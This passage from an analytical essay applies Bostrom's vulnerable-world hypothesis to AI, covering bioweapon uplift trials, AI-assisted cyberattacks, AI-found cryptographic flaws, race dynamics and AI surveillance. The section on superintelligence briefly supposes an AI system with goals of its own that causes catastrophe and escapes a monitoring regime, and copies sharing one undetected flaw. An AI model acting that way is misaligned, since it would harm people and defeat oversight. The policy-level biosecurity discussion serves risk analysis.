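Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but over a few years he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Bostrom's threshold is about 240 times as many deaths as an attack that killed five million people. Amodei's example of something worse is mirror life, which he thinks could destroy all life on Earth in the worst case. He thinks AI might help someone create it much sooner, but he expects this would take an AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

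### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest laboratory test of this worry so far. They wanted to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

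The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though nobody made anything dangerous. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to use. The three central tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three, which four people did with AI (5.2 per cent) and five did without it (6.6 per cent).

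Other results slightly favored the AI group. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help.

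The trial could have missed a fairly large benefit to novices from AI, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these numbers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Amodei says models in mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in relevant areas. A doubling would fit within the range for a typical laboratory task, but a tripling would not.

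The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. Participants struggled to join DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Those are mistakes in analysis, which a better model could avoid without anyone becoming more skilled with their hands. By December 2026 nearly all of the models in the trial were well over a year old. People may also learn to use models better, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. (Heavier users did no better at growing cells, however, so practice alone may not make much difference.)

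On the other hand, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. An attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials, and complete the whole project alone, without attracting attention.

### Later tests

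AI gives novices more help with work they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a long-answer virology test, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

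A model's high score on such tests doesn't necessarily mean that people using it will succeed in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The 77 people in the AI group of Hong's trial could use o3, but 73 of them did not complete the central tasks.

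Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Amodei worries about people with a degree in science or engineering but not in biology. He thinks models without safeguards are probably approaching the point where they could take such a person through the whole process. This is close to Righetti's scenario in which AI enables many more science and engineering graduates to make a virus.

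Most trials have been too small to answer the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies, including two laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. Several of these studies found no significant uplift, but one reported a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

A trial of a newer model has similar problems. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, using only the model they were given. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift", but the trial can't support that conclusion. It was small, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It also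 compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running randomized trials about every six months, separately from companies' hectic release schedules. Even a large effect in a trial might increase the danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift.

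### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. It meets "CB-2" if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about both thresholds, with "some uncertainty".

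The next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise with teams of experts, some of whom worked on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how novel an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but he isn't convinced that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

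These are a company's judgments of its own products. The standard may also have changed between them, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons. They are still useful evidence about which problem is closer. Anthropic accepts that its models could help more people make known weapons, but does not think they can yet replace the experts needed to make new ones.

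That difference matters for Bostrom's hypothesis because a Type-1 vulnerability requires a weapon that is both devastating and available to enough people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 3 per cent of the world's people, well short of Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold. If AI helped thousands of people make pathogens of that kind, they could kill tens of millions, or more if they attacked repeatedly. To devastate civilization in a single attack, they would probably need something new and much deadlier, which according to Anthropic still takes rare expertise to develop.

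### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the closest thing so far to a real test of what happens when a harmful capability becomes cheap and widespread. An attacker doesn't need a laboratory or rare materials, only a computer, an internet connection and a capable AI model. These are almost as easy to get as the glass and batteries in the thought experiment.

As of 3 November 2026, AI seemed to be uncovering far more software flaws without causing a matching increase in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attacks had apparently been increasing for weeks before officials could see the pattern, so a few quiet months after a new capability appears are not very reassuring.

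Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers take software that security testers built to let AI agents probe a network, and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses they exploit, and said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers run more of them.

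These findings don't show whether there are more attackers. A tenfold rise in attacks could come from ten times as many people or from the same people working ten times as fast. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase hostile actors' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals. Either more attackers or faster ones would raise the expected number of attacks, but only an influx of unskilled people would support Amodei's prediction about ability and motive.

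By mid-November 2026, the number of security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Clubic reported that month. This was more than twice the total for all of 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number of exploited flaws rose from at most 700 to about 1,400.

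Defenders are also finding and fixing flaws. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, greater effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, and software may now be in the first stage. Martin also quotes an NCSC official who warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

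Each attack does far less damage than anything in the easy-nukes scenario. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some recent attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. Amodei focuses on biology partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. To meet Bostrom's economic test, attacks would have to reduce output by about $63 trillion a year for more than a decade. At $100 million of damage each, that would take around 630,000 successful attacks a year.

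A simultaneous attack on the power and water supplies of many countries could be far more serious. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Still, engineers can usually restore a damaged system in much less than a decade. The attacks so far support the assumption that some people will do more harm when it becomes easier, but we can infer little from them about how many people would destroy a city.

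### Falling prices and open models

How many people AI empowers also depends on how quickly abilities spread from the best models to cheap ones. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, but less than 18 months later it cost only 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

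Anthropic's models follow the same trend. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor Fable 5 on tests of extended programming work at roughly half the cost per task. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another price cut two months later. Help with known weapons also extends beyond the company's most capable models. Anthropic treats Opus 5, which is no more capable overall than Fable 5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

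A low price is less worrying while the company that runs a model can refuse dangerous requests. The company loses that control if it makes the model's trained parameters public, because anyone can then run or alter the model. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index of AI progress on 3 December 2026. If the lag is similar in biology, open-weight models may soon have CB-1 capabilities, or may have them already. This is a guess, because a model can catch up in programming without catching up in virology.

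In the few months before open models catch up with a new closed model, defenders may be able to fix many of the software flaws it can find. That time is much less useful against pathogens, since few buildings will get better air filters so quickly.

Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web in October 2026, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and can't recall copies already downloaded. People with enough skill and computing power could now try to train the missing knowledge back in.

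### What remains scarce

AI can make the methods for building weapons of mass destruction easier to find and follow. In the easy-nukes thought experiment, the method is the only thing people lack, but most real weapons of mass destruction would require more than a method even if AI were free. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which advice does not supply. A biological weapon requires materials, equipment and tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

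The effect of AI on a project can be limited if it helps with only some of the steps. Suppose that a project has five steps, and a novice has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 95 per cent for two steps that involve only planning and analysis, the overall chance rises to about 11 per cent. The novice is then more than three times as likely to succeed, but still usually fails. If AI also raised the chance to 95 per cent for each of the three physical steps, the overall chance would be about 77 per cent.

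Tacit skill may be a weaker barrier than experts assume. Hong and colleagues expected novices to have trouble growing cells without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests watching someone do the work can replace some in-person training. Most participants still failed the harder tasks, even with eight weeks and a well-stocked laboratory.

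Materials are easier to control than knowledge, though the gaps in DNA screening show that governments have not controlled them well. Physical work may also become easier to buy. Hong and colleagues mention tools that automate laboratory work as one reason their results may not apply in the future. If a customer could order experiments from a robotic laboratory and nobody asked what they were for, a lack of practical skill would no longer be much of an obstacle. But the laboratory's owner could check each order and refuse to carry it out, whereas nobody could do this if people made bombs at home from a battery and a piece of glass, as in the thought experiment.

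## AI as inventor, independent actor and means of policing

AI bears on Bostrom's argument in ways besides helping people follow known methods. AI systems can make discoveries of their own, and they might act on motives that no human has. Companies and states are racing to build more powerful ones. Governments and companies can also use AI to police people, which would change the semi-anarchic default condition.

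### Faster draws from the urn

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. HAWK had survived two years of review by human experts. An attacker could now find a secret key for the smallest test version in roughly 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, or about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from the US government's standards process.

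The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls this a meaningful break but says the attack is practical only against the test version. The model also improved an attack on AES, a very widely used cipher, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Aumasson sees no threat to the full cipher.

If AI speeds up invention, any black ball in the urn will come out sooner, but defenses may arrive sooner too. In the earlier example, a weapon arrived 20 years before its defense, which left a 36 per cent chance of surviving the gap at a risk of 5 per cent a year. Suppose the weapon is 10 years away and the defense 30. If AI makes both arrive ten times as fast, the gap shrinks from 20 years to two and the chance of survival rises to 90 per cent. If AI speeds up only the weapon, the gap grows to 29 years and the chance falls to 23 per cent. The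 second case could happen if people can design a weapon on a computer but have to test, manufacture and distribute the defense.

### A secret in the mathematics

Anthropic announced the July results openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but has been much more guarded about later findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

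The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the research and will not publish their methods (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

The companies' position resembles Szilard's in the 1930s. Banks and websites need a reason to replace their cryptography quickly, but any detail that persuades them could also help an attacker. The companies therefore named no algorithm. Attackers still have a lot to work out, but they can learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which is an attention hazard.

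Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting statements unsettled markets.

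Outsiders had already noticed that cryptography was conspicuously missing from a list of 376 papers that OpenAI had released, an observation Birch passed on in October. On 28 November Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, described speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. He offered a reason to doubt it, but a week later two of the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses. The banned physicists in Bostrom's thought experiment would likewise have tried to guess what the government was hiding.

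Secrecy probably won't last, because two companies found weaknesses independently within months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google has also, to a lesser extent, told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work.

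The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei thinks it is unclear whether every company complied. Reuters reported on the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

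Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing research on 4 December. The companies cited her article in their statement the next day. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to fix systems already in use. But she thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

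She is probably right about cryptography, because a replacement already exists. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the move to post-quantum methods is under way. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A pause of a few months could still be useful if other organizations use it to switch too. But new cryptography won't protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and later learns to decrypt. The case for continued research would be much weaker with easy nukes, since people would have nothing safer to switch to.

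Bostrom mentions that US agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. He warns against concluding too much from the known failures, because a successful attempt to suppress a discovery might never become public.

### Does a superintelligence only add one to the count?

The default condition includes a "recognizably human" range of motives. An AI system with goals of its own might fall outside that range. It might not care about punishment or its own survival, and it could cause a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing something else. We could not use crime statistics to estimate how likely this was. A police force that monitored everyone's physical actions, as in the High-tech Panopticon, could miss what the AI was doing.

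John Sotos, whose model of civilization's lifetime appears above, thinks people worry too much about this. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually all domains. He points out that it could do no harm without a means of affecting the world, such as weapons, laboratories or communication with people. Humans already control dangerous means of this kind, so he argues that a superintelligence would at first add only one member to the group that could use them to end civilization.

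He makes the argument precise with the same model, writing N for the number of people who can end civilization and P for each one's yearly chance of doing so. If they act independently, civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time:

y = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 capable molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 231 years. A superintelligence with the same P raises N to N + 1. Subtracting the new median from the old one gives the time lost:

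ln 0.5 / (N × (N + 1) × ln(1 − P))

This is the old median divided by N + 1. The 3,001st member of the group shortens civilization's median survival time by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 members, one more would shorten it by less than seven hours.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on N being large. If no human can end civilization, N is zero, and all the risk comes from the superintelligence. Sotos argues that many people could already engineer a microbe that spreads as a pandemic, but making one that ends civilization would be much harder.

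The superintelligence might also be far more likely than a human to act. Sotos allows for this by counting something with 100 times the usual probability as 100 people. He considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilization, which is equivalent to 50,000 of his biologists. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks 50,000 humans with that ability are more likely and would come sooner. But adding this superintelligence to the 3,000 biologists of his first example cuts the median from 231 years to about 13.

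His method of counting becomes inaccurate when the yearly probability is much above 10 per cent, but the original survival formula still works. Under that formula, a system with a 90 per cent yearly chance of acting would reduce the median to under four months, with or without the biologists.

Sotos replies that the more likely humans are to end civilization themselves, the less risk a superintelligence can add. If humans already had a 99 per cent chance of ending it within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. This is true, but his 3,000 biologists have only about a 6 per cent chance of doing so in that time, so a superintelligence could add up to about 94 points.

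A computer program can also be copied. Suppose a million copies of an AI system each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization. If the copies act independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 63 per cent. But copies of one system may behave much more alike than a million people would. If they all behave identically, the chance is one in a million. Good testing could therefore make every copy safe at once, but a single missed flaw could be present in all of them and make them all dangerous.

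A superintelligence might invent ways to end civilization that humans don't have. Sotos accepts this but thinks it wouldn't need to, because the existing ways would be enough. This assumes that humans can already end civilization, and the assumption is weakest in a world where nobody yet has a weapon that could do it. He argues more convincingly that even a brilliant plan may require physical things that don't exist yet, such as billions of doses of a virus, and that people could use the delay to respond.

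His practical advice is to secure dangerous equipment, regardless of who might misuse it. This is sensible because a human and an AI system might need the same laboratory, but it offers less protection against a weapon nobody has thought of.

### A race that nobody wants to lose

An AI disaster could happen without anyone wanting to destroy civilization. In an endnote, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to take risks with civilization. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

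Suppose a company believes that launching now carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that two more years of work would reduce this to 1 per cent. It also believes that if it waits, a rival will launch first with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Launching now then looks safer. The rival may believe the same about the company, so both hurry, although both would prefer that everyone waited. Each may also overestimate the other's carelessness, since it is convenient to think competitors are worse.

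Ordinary motives are enough to produce this result, so neither shrinking the apocalyptic residual nor better policing of individuals would help. The companies need a way to make a binding agreement and check that everyone keeps it, and between countries this is a problem of global governance. Bostrom would instead call the disaster Type-0 if the companies would have gone ahead even with such an agreement because they all wrongly thought the system was safe.

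Fear of what a rival could do with a superintelligence gives governments another reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will see a rival's project as a threat because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and will endanger everyone if it loses control. They expect states to threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on model training to physical attacks on data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

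Such threats might slow a race even without a world authority. The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, though, because a nuclear attack is usually obvious, while a government may find it hard to tell whether a rival is training an ordinary model or one that will give it a decisive advantage. If the government waits too long, sabotage may no longer work, so it has a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, make data centers more transparent and build them far from cities. They also say that the problem of defining the threshold for action has no purely technical solution.

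AI could also worsen the original safe-first-strike problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal the locations of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. If one side could find them all, both would have a reason to attack first.

### Policing at a chokepoint

In the easy-nukes scenario, the police have no scarce material to guard, since everyone has glass, metal and a battery. By contrast, a few companies control access to the most capable AI models, and training those models takes large numbers of specialized chips, so preventive policing can focus on the companies and the chips.

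AI companies can scan conversations for signs of misuse, close suspicious accounts and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They can also limit some abilities to customers they have vetted. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

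Mistakes at this chokepoint usually do less harm than mistakes by the police. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom want to build a weapon. If its software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it flags about 100,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Those flags would be a terrible basis for arrests, but most of the people flagged would lose only an answer from a chatbot. A refusal might do more harm to a biologist working on a vaccine, which is a reason to give vetted researchers wider access.

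These safeguards protect only as well as those of the least careful provider of an equally capable model. Most of them cannot be enforced on open-weight models, so they mainly delay misuse until open models are as capable.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation policy with three parts, modeled on controls over weapons of mass destruction. "Compute security" means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small hostile states, by monitoring shipments, maintaining inventories and building location checks into the chips. "Information security" means protecting the trained parameters of the most advanced models from theft. "AI security" means safeguarding against misuse by a model's users, which they compare to screening DNA orders.

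Like bomb-grade uranium, advanced chips are hard to make, and much of their supply comes from Taiwan. But the computing needed for a given AI ability shrinks every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. If the 13-fold yearly fall in AI costs came entirely from needing fewer chips, a task that took 1,000 chips today would take about six in two years. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so the real drop in chip numbers would be smaller. Limits on hardware can therefore delay access to the newest abilities, but they are much less useful for abilities that need few chips. They also restrict training a large model more than using one that somebody else has already trained.

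Governments have adopted parts of this approach. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, though mainly to limit a rival state rather than to stop terrorists. It has since loosened some of the restrictions, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its previously barred H200 chip.

The US government also checks models before release. VandeHei reports that the NSA does this more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that in early December 2026 the NSA was considering further rules for cryptography. These would require people doing sensitive work to have security clearances, and companies to limit their customers' ability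 to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

This is a narrow step away from the default condition, since a state is trying to control a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it. It shares a weakness with the physics ban in Bostrom's story. As long as the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA is stopping dangerous models or protecting its own interests. The NSA also has no authority over developers in other countries, so its reviews would not stop anyone from getting an equally capable open-weight model released abroad.

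### Cheaper watchers

AI could also make general surveillance much cheaper. At one alert per person per day, the Panopticon's human officers would cost about $300 per person per year, or roughly 80 cents an alert. If an AI model could check an alert for one cent, the annual cost would fall to less than $4 per person. A government could then afford to investigate far more false alarms and watch people it would never have paid an officer to watch.

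This makes effective preventive policing easier but removes a protection against tyranny. A government that relies on human officers needs many thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse an order or warn the victims. AI systems might obey every order. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime "unshakable".

Bostrom considers an extreme version in another endnote. Today a ruler who killed much of the population would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. Neither risk would deter a ruler whose AI police force could suppress any resistance and whose robots could replace human workers. Bostrom classes this as a special case of Type-2a because it depends on the incentives of the powerful. He adds that the same technology might weaken the motive for mass killing, since such a ruler would not need to kill people to stay in power,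 and an automated economy could support everyone at little cost.

Better domestic surveillance would not necessarily make states less dangerous to one another, though Bostrom thinks it could help them verify arms agreements. A government could use AI to stop every would-be bomber on its territory and still race its rivals to build a superintelligence.
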